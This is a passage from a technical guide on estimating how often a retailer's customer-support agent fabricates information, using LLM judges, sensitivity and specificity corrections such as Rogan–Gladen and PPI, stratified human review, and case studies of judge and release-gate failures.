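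*LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) reports a case from linguistics in which models checked pairs of sentences where one was supposed to be better than the other. The models agreed with the majority of human judges on about 94% to 95% of the pairs, slightly more often than a panel of five people did. But a panel of models flagged only 1.7% of the pairs as faulty, although 5.5% were. Even if every flag was correct, the panel found less than a third of the faulty pairs.

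Hallucination detectors fail in the same way. SAC3, an existing detection method, found none of the hallucinations in the mental-health answers of Hussain and colleagues. A method that flags nothing would still classify 98% of those answers correctly. Agreement between judges is no more reliable as evidence. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found pairs of judges that gave the same verdict on most items but had a chance-corrected agreement near or below zero.

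Adding more judges may not help either, because models tend to miss the same errors. In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), 14 models checked labels that other models had produced. They unanimously recognised 58% of the valid labels but only 2% of the invalid ones. Every model missed 26% of the invalid labels, so no vote among the 14 could have caught them. Many of the models are old, so the figures may be better today, but a company can find out only by testing its judges against people.

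Test sets full of errors can mislead in the opposite direction. *Beyond Final Answers* (2026) tested a judge on records of AI agents doing industrial work. The judge had a sensitivity of 92.2%, a precision of 79.7% and a kappa of 0.456. It missed 12 hallucinations and flagged 36 correct records. These figures imply that the test contained only about 70 correct records and that the judge flagged half of them. A judge with the same sensitivity and specificity would flag about 52% of the retailer's conversations, and only about one flag in 19 would be right.

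When a vendor quotes a judge's accuracy, agreement or precision, a company should ask for both sensitivity and specificity, with the counts behind them. It should also ask which types of error the test included, since a judge may be good at spotting invented policies but bad at spotting items that don't exist.

### A release gate that caught almost nothing

In June 2026, Lumivate published a study of a judge that seemed to be working but had almost no effect. Zhang and colleagues tested the company's ordering agent with the menu of a Singapore coffee brand. Software generated the customer's side of each conversation (a "round"), usually five to nine messages in English or Mandarin. The scenarios included cancellations, large groups and dietary restrictions.

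The judge scored each round and could add a note about a suspected bug. A separate release gate gave the pass-or-fail result that could block a release. People then read the full conversations, including the tool calls, and recorded what had gone wrong.

| Rounds | What reviewers confirmed | Caught automatically | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 166–196 | 9 recurring problems | 2 (22%) | 6% to 55% |
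| 166–265 | 23 separate defects | 0 (0%) | 0% to 14% |

Both catches in the top row more likely came from a list of low-scoring cases, which the software compiled from the judge's scores, than from the gate. Zhang and colleagues credit the gate, but it failed nothing in the larger batch, which includes the rounds with these catches.

The gate missed the defects because Lumivate hadn't connected it to the judge's scores. It failed a round only if the agent crashed, gave no response or failed one of a few fixed checks. In a set of 220 rounds, the judge wrote a suspected-bug note in 125, and the gate passed all 220. In an earlier set of 381 rounds, the gate failed 121, all because the agent hadn't responded. The judge wrote a note in 144 of the rounds where the agent did respond, and the gate passed all 144.

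Another obstacle was that the judge's form covered only intent, brand voice and personalisation. People confirmed 30 recurring problems across all the batches, and half concerned other things, such as tracking the cart or handling allergies. In one scenario, a customer who already has a drink in the cart mentions a newly discovered dairy allergy and asks to confirm the order anyway. The judge recorded a fault in this type of conversation under brand voice.

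Zhang and colleagues conclude that the judge detected most of the problems but the system around it discarded the information. The second claim is well supported because it follows from the software's design. The first is less certain because nobody checked whether the judge's 125 notes were correct. The judge wrote notes in 57% of rounds, but two annotators independently labelled 80 rounds and between them found defects in only 20%. If those 80 rounds were typical and the annotators missed little, at most about a third of the notes described a real defect. In that case, connecting the notes directly to the gate would have blocked many sound conversations.

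The study also covers only one agent, one brand and one judge, and its numbers are small. The software was designed to generate many of the complicated conversations in which the gate does worst, so the gate would probably miss a smaller share of defects with real customers. A single analyst established the 23 defects. The study counts recurring problems and defects rather than conversations, so the 22% and 0% aren't per-conversation sensitivities, and the retailer can't use them to adjust its own flag rate.

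The retailer can still check for the same fault by running a few test conversations with known fabrications of each kind through its whole system and confirming that each one is counted in the reported flag rate. If the system never reports a flag, no correction formula can recover the true fabrication rate.

### When the labels are wrong

At T-Tech, the labels caused as much trouble as the judge. In November 2026, Stoianov and colleagues published a study of the bank's support agent. They developed the agent's hallucination judge on 660 labelled answers, mainly by adding missing business rules, stopping the judge from treating the customer's messages as evidence, and repairing data damaged during preparation. They then stopped changing the judge and tested it on 1,025 other answers. Three to five annotators reviewed each answer, and the team counted an answer as wrong if at least one of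 them flagged it.

The judge had a precision of 0.83, a sensitivity of 0.74 and a kappa of 0.378. Together with the 291 disagreements that the team reports, these figures imply the following counts:

| | At least one annotator flagged it | No annotator flagged it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flagged it | 523 | 107 | 630 |
| Judge passed it | 184 | 211 | 395 |
| Total | 707 | 318 | 1,025 |

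The annotators flagged 69% of the answers, and the judge's specificity was only 66%. Counting an answer as wrong only if two or three annotators had flagged it raised kappa to only 0.405 or 0.434, so stray flags from single annotators weren't the main problem.

The team then read all 291 disagreements:

| What the audit found | Disagreements |
|---|---|
| The judge missed a real error | 103 |
| Annotators flagged a currency symbol that the review software had corrupted | 70 |
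| The judge flagged an unsupported addition that annotators considered harmless | 67 |
| The judge flagged a missing piece of required information that annotators had overlooked | 40 |
| Other | 11 |

Display faults and differences in criteria account for 177 of the disagreements, or 61%. The 67 harmless additions and 40 omissions make up all 107 apparent false alarms, so the judge had followed its instructions in every one. The 103 real misses are a more serious weakness. When the team corrected the labels for the 70 corrupted symbols and the 40 omissions, kappa rose to 0.619. The corrected counts give a sensitivity of about 83% and a specificity of about 81%, with the harmless additions still counted as false alarms. The retailer would count many of these additions as fabrications, because its definition includes unsupported statements even when they are harmless.

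The team also checked 124 answers that both the judge and an annotator had flagged, but for which the judge had reported only a broken rule. In 69 of them, the judge had found a real violation, while the annotators had flagged a corrupted currency symbol. These answers count as successful detections, but the judge and the annotators agreed only by accident. In *Beyond Final Answers*, people and the judge both found a hallucination in another 32 cases but disagreed about its type or location. The retailer should therefore have its reviewers and its judge each mark the claim they object to, and then check whether they marked the same one.

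T-Tech's team didn't re-read the 211 answers that both sides had passed, so the audit leaves out any errors that everyone missed, and the true sensitivity may be lower than 83%.

Other teams have also re-examined disagreements and decided in the judge's favor. OpenAI had people independently assess claims that its web-searching grader had extracted for the GPT-5 factuality figures, and they agreed with the grader on 75% of them. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and concluded that the grader tended to correctly identify more errors than people did. That may well be true, since people checking general facts can easily miss a source. But OpenAI published neither sensitivity nor specificity and didn't explain how it had chosen the claims. 25% disagreement is large when the grader marked only 4.5% of gpt-5-thinking's claims as wrong. Unless the tested claims were much harder than usual, that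 4.5% could be far from the true rate.

*Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* used two models to recheck news summaries that people had already labelled. When both models contradicted the original label, two of the researchers sided with the models in 71% of cases on one dataset and 87% on the other, but they could see the models' explanations while they decided. When the two researchers disagreed, a vote that included the models' verdicts settled the label. The team also accepted every label that both models agreed with, without rereading those summaries.

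Such audits can reveal mistakes in human labels, but they can't score the judge fairly. When the retailer's adjudicator settles disagreements, the screen should hide which verdict came from the judge. The retailer can then publish the judge's sensitivity against the original blind labels and, separately, against the corrected ones.

### One agent, eight measurements

T-Tech published many error rates for the same agent, and they range from 0.6% to 12.1%:

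| Rate | What it counts | Conversations | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.6% of text answers | Unsupported or distorted statements and broken response rules | 500 that the older bot had passed to staff | GPT-5.5 |
| 9.5%, 1.5% and 1.7% of text answers | The same | The same 500 | GPT-5.2, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
| 7.1% of text answers | The same | 500 similar ones from two weeks later | GPT-5.5 |
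| 0.6% of answers | Factual claims that the agent's evidence doesn't support | 800 live conversations | Human assessors |
| 0.9% of conversations | Critical consultation errors | The same 800 | Human assessors |
| 0.7% of conversation segments | Critical consultation errors | 722 live segments from a later trial | Human assessors |
| 9.3% of interactions | Any consultation error | Live interactions from the later trial | Human assessors |
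| 12.1% of consultations | Any consultation error | 13,615 live consultations after launch | Human assessors |

The spread from 1.5% to 9.5% in the first two rows comes entirely from the choice of judge. The 8.6% and 7.1% rates were measured with the same judge and definition, but the 7.1% comes from a later sample, and chance could explain the difference between the two rates.

The gap between 8.6% and 0.6% is harder to explain because the definition, the traffic and the judge all changed. Broken rules account for very little of it. The judge flagged 8.0% of the answers for distorting the evidence, so at most 0.6% were flagged only for other reasons. The traffic probably matters more, since the live sample also included easy requests. The choice of judge matters too, because Kimi K3 flagged only 1.5% even of the hard conversations, and the T-Tech audit showed that people overlook or excuse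 some of what GPT-5.5 flags. T-Tech doesn't report how many answers GPT-5.5 would have flagged in the 800 live conversations. That figure would separate the effect of the traffic from that of the judge.

The 9.3% rate is high because it measures something other than fabrication. The most common faults in that review were advice unrelated to the customer's needs (6.6% of interactions), unrelated questions (3.2%) and unrelated actions (1.5%), none of which requires the agent to invent anything. The critical-error rates are lower because they count only the worst mistakes. The difference between 0.9% and 0.7% could easily be due to chance.

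After launch, the rate of consultation errors of any kind was 12.1%, compared with 9.3% in the trial. The agent may have got worse, but T-Tech warns that the mix of requests and the review samples may also have changed. The trial figure is also imprecise. The review covered 747 interactions, including those with the older bot. If about half involved the new agent, the margin of error is about three percentage points either way.

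The 0.6% figure is the most relevant to the retailer's question because it measures unsupported claims in ordinary traffic. It is a rate per answer, so the share of conversations affected would be higher. The same study also produced a figure of 12.1%, which someone could quote accurately to make the agent look bad.

### The same answers under different judges

T-Tech's four judges aren't an unusual case. DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, had five models judge answers from two small models trained to coach dental hygiene students. Each small model answered the same 200 practice scenarios. The judges received the same instructions, which asked whether an answer contained an invented or unsupported claim:

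| Judge | Granite-4.1-8B's answers flagged | Qwen3-8B's answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Granite-4.2-30B | 3.5% | 4.5% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | 11.5% | 14.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 15.5% | 19.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 17.0% | 20.0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 21.5% | 39.0% |

The answers within each column are identical, yet the highest flag rate is six to nine times the lowest. The judges also disagreed about which answers to flag, not just how strict to be. Of the 400 answers, Claude Sonnet 5.5 flagged 69 and GPT-6.1 Sol flagged 121. They gave the same verdict on 80.5% of all answers, but only 56 answers were flagged by both, and kappa is about 0.47.

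GPT-6.1 Sol flagged 39 answers that no other judge flagged. Gemma-4-31B-it flagged only two such answers, while Granite-4.2-30B did not flag 79 answers that at least two other judges flagged. Agreement with other judges doesn't show that a judge is accurate, since GPT-6.1 Sol may have found 39 real hallucinations that the others missed. DeShong and colleagues can't tell whether it did, because no dental expert has labelled the answers. For the same reason, they don't know whether any of the ten percentages in the table is close to the true rate.

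Like T-Tech's judges, these five disagreed about the rate but agreed on which model was better. All of them flagged Qwen3-8B's answers more often than Granite-4.1-8B's, but by different amounts. GPT-6.1 Sol's flag rates for the two dental coaches were 17.5 percentage points apart. The other four judges found gaps of 1 to 3.5 points, which could be due to chance.

*Delulu* (2026) tests whether models can spot invented elements in program code, using 1,951 labelled pairs of correct and faulty completions. The judges differed more in how many errors they missed than in how reliable their flags were. Sensitivity ranged from 72% to 94%, while precision for the best six judges was between 93% and 99%. Half of the completions were faulty, so precision would be much lower on traffic with few errors. A company that reads only the flagged conversations can't tell how many errors its judge misses.

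The retailer therefore has to test the judge against people again whenever it changes the judge's model, even if the instructions stay the same. It can reuse its labelled conversations if they still resemble current ones and nobody has used them to improve the new judge.

### Comparing averages instead of verdicts

Some studies compare only the average scores that people and judges give. Singh, Purwar and Srivastava (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation*, did this for 242 conversations between customers and voice agents in retail and telecoms. Three annotators scored the conversations, and so did GPT-4.1 and GPT-5. In both industries, the judges came close to people on how efficiently the agent used its turns. In telecoms, they were far apart on safety. The table gives the first annotator's scores, which the study used as its human baseline:

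| Telecom measure | Human | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation recall: required confirmations that the agent asked for | 100.0% | 93.1% | 99.5% |
| Safety recall: confirmations asked for, as a share of cases that required one | 86.0% | 18.7% | 20.4% |
| Irreversible actions taken only after the customer confirmed | 99.3% | 19.9% | 18.6% |
| Goals achieved despite a speech-recognition error | 5.1% | 27.0% | 31.7% |

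People were more lenient than the judges on safety, because they gave the agent higher scores and Singh and colleagues define a higher score as a safer agent. Singh and colleagues nevertheless interpret the scores as a sign that people are stricter. The annotator found that the agent almost always waited for confirmation before an irreversible action, but according to the judges' scores it usually didn't. The other two annotators also gave the agent high safety scores, so the gap doesn't depend on one person's opinion.

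The first two measures have nearly the same definition, yet each judge's scores on them differ by a factor of about five. A judge that couldn't recognise a confirmation would have scored low on both, so the wording of the instructions is a more likely cause. Singh and colleagues suspect the problem lies in cases where the agent correctly hands a customer over to a person. In these cases, the judges sometimes credited the agent for caution and sometimes marked it down for not finishing the task. The retailer's judge could make a similar mistake if its instructions don't specify how to treat a handover.

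The study also didn't compare human and judge scores conversation by conversation, so we can't tell whether people and judges found fault with the same ones. On the retail conversations, the judges' scores and the human scores had correlations above 0.9 across the ten measures, but that means only that both gave high marks on the same measures. A judge whose average matched the human average exactly could still have flagged the wrong conversations, with its false alarms offsetting its misses.

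## Turning judge flags into an estimate of the true rate

Over four months of human review, the retailer's judge flagged 75% of the conversations that contained a fabrication and 3% of the clean ones. It flags 5.16% of all conversations. If its error rates are the same across the month's traffic, 3% of conversations contain a fabrication.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

The judge's flags are a mixture of real fabrications and false alarms:

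flag rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate).

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. For the retailer, it gives

(0.0516 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.75 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.0216 / 0.72 = 3.0%.

The retailer can now fill in the four cells of its two-by-two table:

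| | Contains a fabrication | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flags it | 22,500 | 29,100 | 51,600 |
| Judge passes it | 7,500 | 940,900 | 948,400 |
| Total | 30,000 | 970,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 22,500 of the 51,600 flags are correct, a precision of 44%. The judge also misses 7,500 fabricating conversations, but its false alarms outnumber its misses, so the flag rate is higher than the true rate. Because the retailer measured the judge against its reviewers, the 3.0% estimate still leaves out fabrications that the reviewers missed.

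The result depends heavily on specificity:

| | Specificity 96% | Specificity 97% | Specificity 98% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity 65% | 1.9% | 3.5% | 5.0% |
| Sensitivity 75% | 1.6% | 3.0% | 4.3% |
| Sensitivity 85% | 1.4% | 2.6% | 3.8% |

An error of one percentage point in specificity changes the estimate more than an error of ten points in sensitivity, because specificity applies to the 970,000 clean conversations and sensitivity to only the 30,000 that contain fabrications. If the retailer used a specificity below 94.84%, the estimated rate would be negative.

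All three inputs must also use the same unit. Zhang and colleagues calculated that a gate with a 10% flag rate could imply a true rate from 29% to 56%. They present this range only as an illustration, because they assumed the specificity and used Lumivate's catch rate for recurring problems as the sensitivity.

### Why a flag rate of zero can't be corrected

When the flag rate is zero, the numerator becomes specificity − 1, which can't be positive, so the estimate is zero or negative however often the agent fabricates. For a gate like Lumivate's, which couldn't fail anything for poor quality, sensitivity is 0 and specificity is 1, so the formula becomes 0/0. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a zero flag rate from such a gate puts no limit on the true rate and that only human review can.

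For the retailer, a flag rate of zero would be a sign of a fault. A judge with 97% specificity flags about three in every hundred clean conversations, so its flag rate should be near 3% even if the agent never fabricates.

### The confidence interval

With a million conversations, the flag rate has a margin of error of only 0.04 percentage points, but the true rate is much less certain. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give an interval with two sources of error, the conversations the judge checked and the calibration sample that people labelled. In the retailer's terms, the standard error is approximately

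√[ f(1 − f)/n + (1 − r)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m_c + r² × Se(1 − Se)/m_f ] / J.

Here f is the flag rate, n is the number of conversations the judge checked, and r is the estimated true rate. Se is the judge's sensitivity, measured on m_f fabricating conversations, and Sp is its specificity, measured on m_c clean ones. J is Se + Sp − 1, known as Youden's index. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that flags clean and fabricating conversations equally often. Dividing by J makes every error larger when the judge is weak.

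The retailer's four months of review covered 120 fabricating and 3,880 clean conversations. With these counts, Lee and colleagues' full formula, which also makes small adjustments for rare events, gives an interval of 2.2% to 3.8%. With only the first month's 30 fabricating and 970 clean conversations, the interval is 1.4% to 4.6%. In both cases, more than four-fifths of the variance (the standard error squared) comes from uncertainty about specificity, and less than 1% comes from uncertainty about the flag rate. Running the judge on more conversations would therefore barely narrow the interval.

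Lee and colleagues tested the method on simulated data, with 10,000 repetitions for each setting. Intervals calculated without correcting for the judge's mistakes almost never contained the true value, except at a few settings where the mistakes canceled out. The corrected intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time. If the retailer only needs to know whether the rate is below some limit, *Noisy but Valid* (2026) describes a hypothesis test that also accounts for uncertainty about the judge's error rates.

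The calibration sample doesn't need equal numbers of fabricating and clean conversations. Lee and colleagues start with a pilot of about ten of each and then aim for this ratio:

m_f / m_c ≈ f/(1 − f) × √((1 − Se)/(1 − Sp)).

For 1,000 labels, this means about 136 fabricating and 864 clean conversations. The formula assumes a nearly perfect judge. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) gives a more exact rule, which results in 73 fabricating and 927 clean conversations, with a standard error of 0.78 percentage points. A balanced sample of 500 each would have a standard error of 1.03 points, worse than the 0.81 from taking 1,000 conversations at random.

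However, reviewers have to read a conversation to know whether it contains a fabrication. At a true rate of 3%, they would have to read about 2,400 random conversations to find 73 with fabrications. They could then estimate the true rate without the judge, using the share of those 2,400 conversations that contain fabrications, with a standard error of 0.35 percentage points.

### Sensitivity and specificity swap in the published formula

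Lee and colleagues estimate accuracy, the share of correct answers, so they count a correct answer as a "positive", while the retailer counts a fabrication as one. Their sensitivity is therefore the retailer's specificity, and vice versa. To use their software, the retailer has to enter its pass rate of 94.84%, a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 75%. The result is an accuracy of 97.0%, which means a fabrication rate of 3.0%.

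If the retailer entered its own sensitivity and specificity without swapping them, the estimated accuracy would be 128%. The published method lowers interval limits above 100% to 100%, so this mistake could make the agent look perfect.

### Reviewing flagged and passed conversations

The retailer can also estimate the true rate without working out sensitivity or specificity first, by stratified sampling with the judge's flagged and passed conversations as the two groups:

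true rate = flag rate × share of flagged conversations with a fabrication + (1 − flag rate) × share of passed conversations with a fabrication.

Kim (2026) recommends this kind of two-stage design in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*. Kim objects to the usual practice of collecting human labels to show that a judge agrees with people and then relying on the judge alone. In a two-stage design, the human labels determine the estimate and the judge only makes it more precise, so even a bad judge doesn't bias the result.

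Suppose reviewers read 230 flagged conversations and find fabrications in 100, then read 770 passed ones and find fabrications in six. The estimate is

5.16% × 100/230 + 94.84% × 6/770 = 2.24% + 0.74% = 2.98%.

The way the retailer divides 1,000 reviews makes a large difference to the standard error:

| Design | Flagged | Passed | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample, ignoring the judge | about 52 | about 948 | 0.54 |
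| Mostly flagged | 900 | 100 | 0.84 |
| Even split | 500 | 500 | 0.39 |
| Best split | 230 | 770 | 0.35 |

The best split gives each group a number of reviews proportional to its share of all conversations multiplied by √(q(1 − q)), where q is the fraction of the group's conversations that contain a fabrication. This product is 0.0516 × 0.496 = 0.026 for the flagged group and 0.9484 × 0.089 = 0.084 for the passed group, so about 23% of reviews go to the flagged group and 77% to the passed group. With this split, 1,000 reviews give as precise an estimate as about 2,400 from a simple random sample.

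Most of the review effort should therefore go to conversations the judge passed, even though reviewers will find a fabrication in fewer than one in a hundred of them. Each passed conversation they read represents about 1,230 others, while each flagged one represents about 220. Overlooking one of the six fabrications in the passed group therefore lowers the estimate by 0.12 points, compared with 0.02 for one in the flagged group.

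The estimate is also based on only six cases. The 95% interval for the passed group's rate runs from about 0.4% to 1.7%, so the judge may be missing between 3,400 and 16,000 fabricating conversations a month.

Reviewers should see the two groups in one shuffled list, with the judge's verdicts hidden. The weighted results also keep the judge's measured accuracy up to date. In this example, the judge's sensitivity is 2.24/2.98, or 75%.

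An even split does well here because the flagged group is so mixed, but it can do badly with other groupings. Choi and colleagues grouped GPT-5.5's answers to a multiple-choice test by the model's stated confidence and simulated many partial reviews. With 200 labels, an even split among the groups gave a typical error of 4.56 percentage points, because it wasted labels on very small groups. Splitting the labels in proportion to group size gave 2.46, and the best split gave 2.41. A company that doesn't know the rates in its groups should split its first reviews roughly by group size and adjust later.

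Groups can also combine verdicts with topics. In an example from Kim, the judge predicts human ratings well in one of two equal groups and poorly in the other. The most efficient design needs 33 human reviews in the first group and 61 in the second. A design that puts most of the reviews in the first group needs 195 in total for the same precision. If the judge reports its confidence, the retailer can use that too. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) divides items into equal-sized groups by the judge's confidence, which could help the retailer separate conversations the judge passed with low confidence from those it passed with high confidence.

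### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, or PPI, is a closely related method that works with a simple random sample. It takes the judge's flag rate on all conversations and subtracts the average difference between the judge and people in the reviewed sample. In the retailer's first 1,000 reviews, the judge flagged 5.2% and people found fabrications in 3.0%, so the estimate is

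5.16% − (5.2% − 3.0%) = 2.96%.

A refined version called PPI++ starts from the human result and adjusts it only partly for the difference in flag rates:

estimate = human-review rate + λ × (flag rate on all conversations − flag rate in the reviewed sample).

The best value of the weight λ depends on how well the judge predicts the human verdict. For the retailer, it is about 0.43, which is the share of flagged conversations that contain fabrications (43.6%) minus the share of passed conversations that do (0.8%). The judge has no influence on the estimate when λ is 0, and the formula becomes ordinary PPI when λ is 1.

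*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proved that for yes-or-no verdicts and large random samples, PPI++ with the best weight is as precise as any standard method can be. Ordinary PPI is less precise, and Rogan–Gladen is less precise still. For the retailer, with 1,000 random reviews, the standard error is 0.45 percentage points for PPI++, 0.60 for PPI and 0.81 for Rogan–Gladen. Rogan–Gladen is the least precise because it uses the reviewed sample only to measure the judge's errors and ignores how many fabrications reviewers found in it.

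Ordinary PPI also does worse here than the plain human count, whose standard error is 0.54. It treats every flag as a full fabrication, although fewer than half of the flags are correct.

The gap was much larger on real data. Chen and colleagues used people's votes on which of two chatbot answers was better, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges and human labels for a tenth of the comparisons. The 90% intervals were 27 to 30 percentage points wide with PPI++ and 76 to 96 points wide with Rogan–Gladen. These judges had J values of only 0.14 to 0.46, compared with 0.72 for the retailer's judge, and each test had fewer than 50 labels.

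PPI++ with a random sample is still less precise than the best flagged-and-passed split, because a random sample of 1,000 contains only about 52 flagged conversations. The retailer should use the split when it can choose which conversations people review, and PPI++ when it already has a random sample.

### When the calibration sample is out of date

So far, the labelled conversations have come from the same month as the flags. Companies often reuse old labels, which changes how the methods rank.

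Suppose an update doubles the agent's true rate to 6%, while the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. The flag rate rises from 5.16% to 7.32%. If the retailer has only its old labels, the estimate for each method is the old human-review rate of 3.0% plus some weight times the change in the flag rate:

| Method | Weight | Estimate from old labels (true rate 6%) | Standard error with 1,000 new random reviews |
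|---|---|---|---|
| Human count | 0 | 3.0% | 0.54 |
| PPI++ | 0.43 | 3.9% | 0.45 |
| PPI | 1 | 5.2% | 0.60 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 1/J = 1.39 | 6.0% | 0.81 |

Weighting flagged and passed conversations by their old fabrication rates also gives 3.9%. When fabrications become more common, the rates in both groups rise, so the old rates are too low.

Lee and colleagues make this argument for Rogan–Gladen. They compared the methods in a simulation where the test data and the calibration data had different true rates, and only Rogan–Gladen remained unbiased. Chen and colleagues assume that both datasets come from the same population and leave other cases to future work, so the two papers don't contradict each other. PPI++ is more precise with labels from a new random sample, but Rogan–Gladen is the only method in the table that can follow a change in the true rate when the labels are old.

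But this works only if the judge catches the same share of fabrications, and passes the same share of clean conversations, in the old and new data. Lee and colleagues justify the assumption by pointing out that companies use the same judge and instructions for both. They acknowledge that it can fail if the length or style of answers affects the judge, so they suggest measuring its error rates separately for groups such as short and long answers.

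Extra labels from confirmed complaints can also violate the assumption, because they tend to make sensitivity look too high. If they raised the retailer's measured sensitivity to 90%, the corrected rate would be 2.5% instead of 3.0%.

An update to the agent can also change the judge's error rates, even when customers' questions stay the same. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) calls this "transport failure". It recommends labelling some of the new agent's answers and checking whether the old correction is still right on average. If it isn't, the company should recalibrate the judge or not report a rate.

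Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, found that judges' error rates often depend on the agent. The study covered 35 coding agents on 250 programming tasks and two customer-service agents on 155 airline and retail tasks. Every judge in the main analysis had different error rates for different agents, even on the same tasks with the same outcome. Judges were more likely to accept failed code from a stronger agent. In customer service, one judge preferred the agent that had done worse by nine percentage points, because it penalised the other agent for a procedural habit that the official scoring ignored.

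### Comparing two agents

A comparison is especially vulnerable to this problem because the difference between two agents is usually small. Suppose the retailer's new agent lowers the true rate from 3.0% to 2.5%, but it writes longer answers and the judge's specificity falls from 97% to 96%. The flag rate rises to 5.78%. If the retailer corrects this with the old agent's calibration, the estimate is

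(0.0578 − 0.03) / 0.72 ≈ 3.9%.

After correction, the better agent looks worse by 0.9 points. The uncorrected flag rates also make it look worse, but by only 0.6 points. The correction makes the comparison worse because it divides the effect of the judge's changed behavior by J.

In Li's coding data, using the old version's calibration for the new version raised the average error in comparisons from 3.8 to 19.5 percentage points. Cases where J was close to zero probably contributed a lot to that average. In 24.6% of the resampled datasets, at least one J fell to zero or below and the correction failed. The judges saw only the code and a description of the problem, which may be harder to assess than a support conversation with its evidence record.

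Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that a shared calibration can give a wrong estimate whose interval excludes the true difference. On biology questions from a multiple-choice test, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, both small models. With Mistral Large as the judge, the uncorrected scores put Gemma 12.7 points behind. The Rogan–Gladen correction with a shared calibration widened that gap to 33 points, with an interval of 19 to 49 points. The judge's J was only 0.09 for Gemma's answers, compared with 0.38 for Qwen's.

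Calibrating separately for each model helped only partly. The Rogan–Gladen interval ran from Gemma being 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, by 14.9 points, but its interval of 5.9 to 23.7 points didn't include the true difference.

Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each agent and reporting the difference with a confidence interval. A large difference rules out a shared calibration, but a small one doesn't prove that sharing is safe. For example, the two models were almost equally accurate on mathematics questions, and the intervals for the difference in J included zero. Yet under Rogan–Gladen with a shared calibration, Gemma was estimated to be 5.7 or 8.9 points behind, depending on the judge, and the intervals for both gaps excluded zero.

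The check would be even weaker for the retailer. With 970 clean conversations from each agent, the difference between the two measured specificities has a standard error of about 0.8 points. The retailer would therefore usually miss a one-point drop, which is enough to reverse the comparison in the example.

The safer approach is to review new samples of flagged and passed conversations from both agents. With 1,000 reviews per agent, split optimally between flagged and passed conversations, the estimated difference between the two agents' rates has a standard error of about 0.5 percentage points. The retailer can then detect a difference of around one point, but it would need roughly four times as many reviews to detect half a point as reliably.

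If both agents handle the same test conversations, the retailer can compare them case by case, which removes some of the variation. The judge saves little human work in such comparisons. Li found that it narrowed the intervals by only 5% when people had labelled 80 tasks. Two versions of an agent mostly succeed and fail on the same tasks, so the judge has few differences to predict.

### When human review alone is better

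The retailer should count fabrications in 1,000 random conversations rather than use the same 1,000 to calibrate the Rogan–Gladen correction, because the standard error is 0.54 percentage points for the count and 0.81 for the correction. With a sensitivity of 75%, the judge would need a specificity of about 99% before the correction became more precise than the count.

Few judges in published tests were good enough to reverse this ranking. Lee and colleagues tested seven on people's preferences between chatbot answers, and human labels alone gave a more precise estimate than any judge's corrected scores. On another test, GPT-4.1-mini's corrected scores were more precise than human labels alone. Choi and colleagues had eight models judge one another's answers, and calibrating the judge required fewer human labels than counting directly in only 6 of 56 pairings on text questions and in none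 on questions with images. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers with 84% accuracy, but calibrating it would have taken four times as many labels as a direct count.

These comparisons apply to Rogan–Gladen. Using the judge to sort conversations for human review is much more efficient. The retailer could run its judge on 10,000 random conversations for about $260, then have people review 230 of the flagged ones and 770 of the passed ones, which would give a standard error of 0.36 points. Matching that precision with human review alone would take about 1,250 more reviews and cost $2,500 to $16,600, at the retailer's estimated $2.00 to $13.30 each.

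Human review alone makes sense when the judge's flags hardly predict what reviewers find, or when there are too few labels to estimate rates in both the flagged and unflagged groups. It is also simpler for a small business whose agent holds only 500 conversations a month. Two people can each read all of them, which leaves only the fabrications they both missed to estimate.

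## Why users report far fewer errors than judges find

At a true rate of 3%, the retailer's agent fabricates something in 30,000 conversations a month, but customers report an error in only 1,200. A fabrication is counted only if the customer notices it and bothers to tell the retailer, and staff then recognise the message as a complaint about something the agent made up. Customers also report things that aren't fabrications, so fewer than 1,200 of the 30,000 conversations are reported for a fabrication.

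### Where reports come from

| Channel | What it catches well | Why the count misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-down button | The exact answer the customer disliked | Customers also press it for correct answers that were slow or unwelcome |
| Correction in the chat | Errors about the customer's own order or account | Nobody counts it unless software searches the messages |
| Complaint to staff | Errors that cost money | It may arrive weeks later, and staff may file it under refunds |
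| Reopened ticket | Problems the agent claimed to have solved | The customer may be back for a different reason |
| App-store review | Errors that made someone angry enough to post | Staff can rarely match the review to a conversation |

The retailer's 1,200 reports are complaints to staff and thumbs-downs with a comment that the agent was wrong. The retailer counts each conversation once, even if the customer complained twice. Nobody searches the chats for corrections or links reopened tickets to earlier conversations, so telling the agent "that's not my address" doesn't count toward the report rate.

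### How many errors people notice

Customers can spot some errors at once because they know the facts themselves, such as what they ordered. To catch an error about a policy, they have to look the policy up or wait for something to go wrong. Jake Moffatt had no reason to doubt Air Canada's chatbot until the airline refused his refund. Some customers never find out. If the agent wrongly tells a customer that sale boots can't be returned, she will probably keep them and never learn that she had 30 days to return them.

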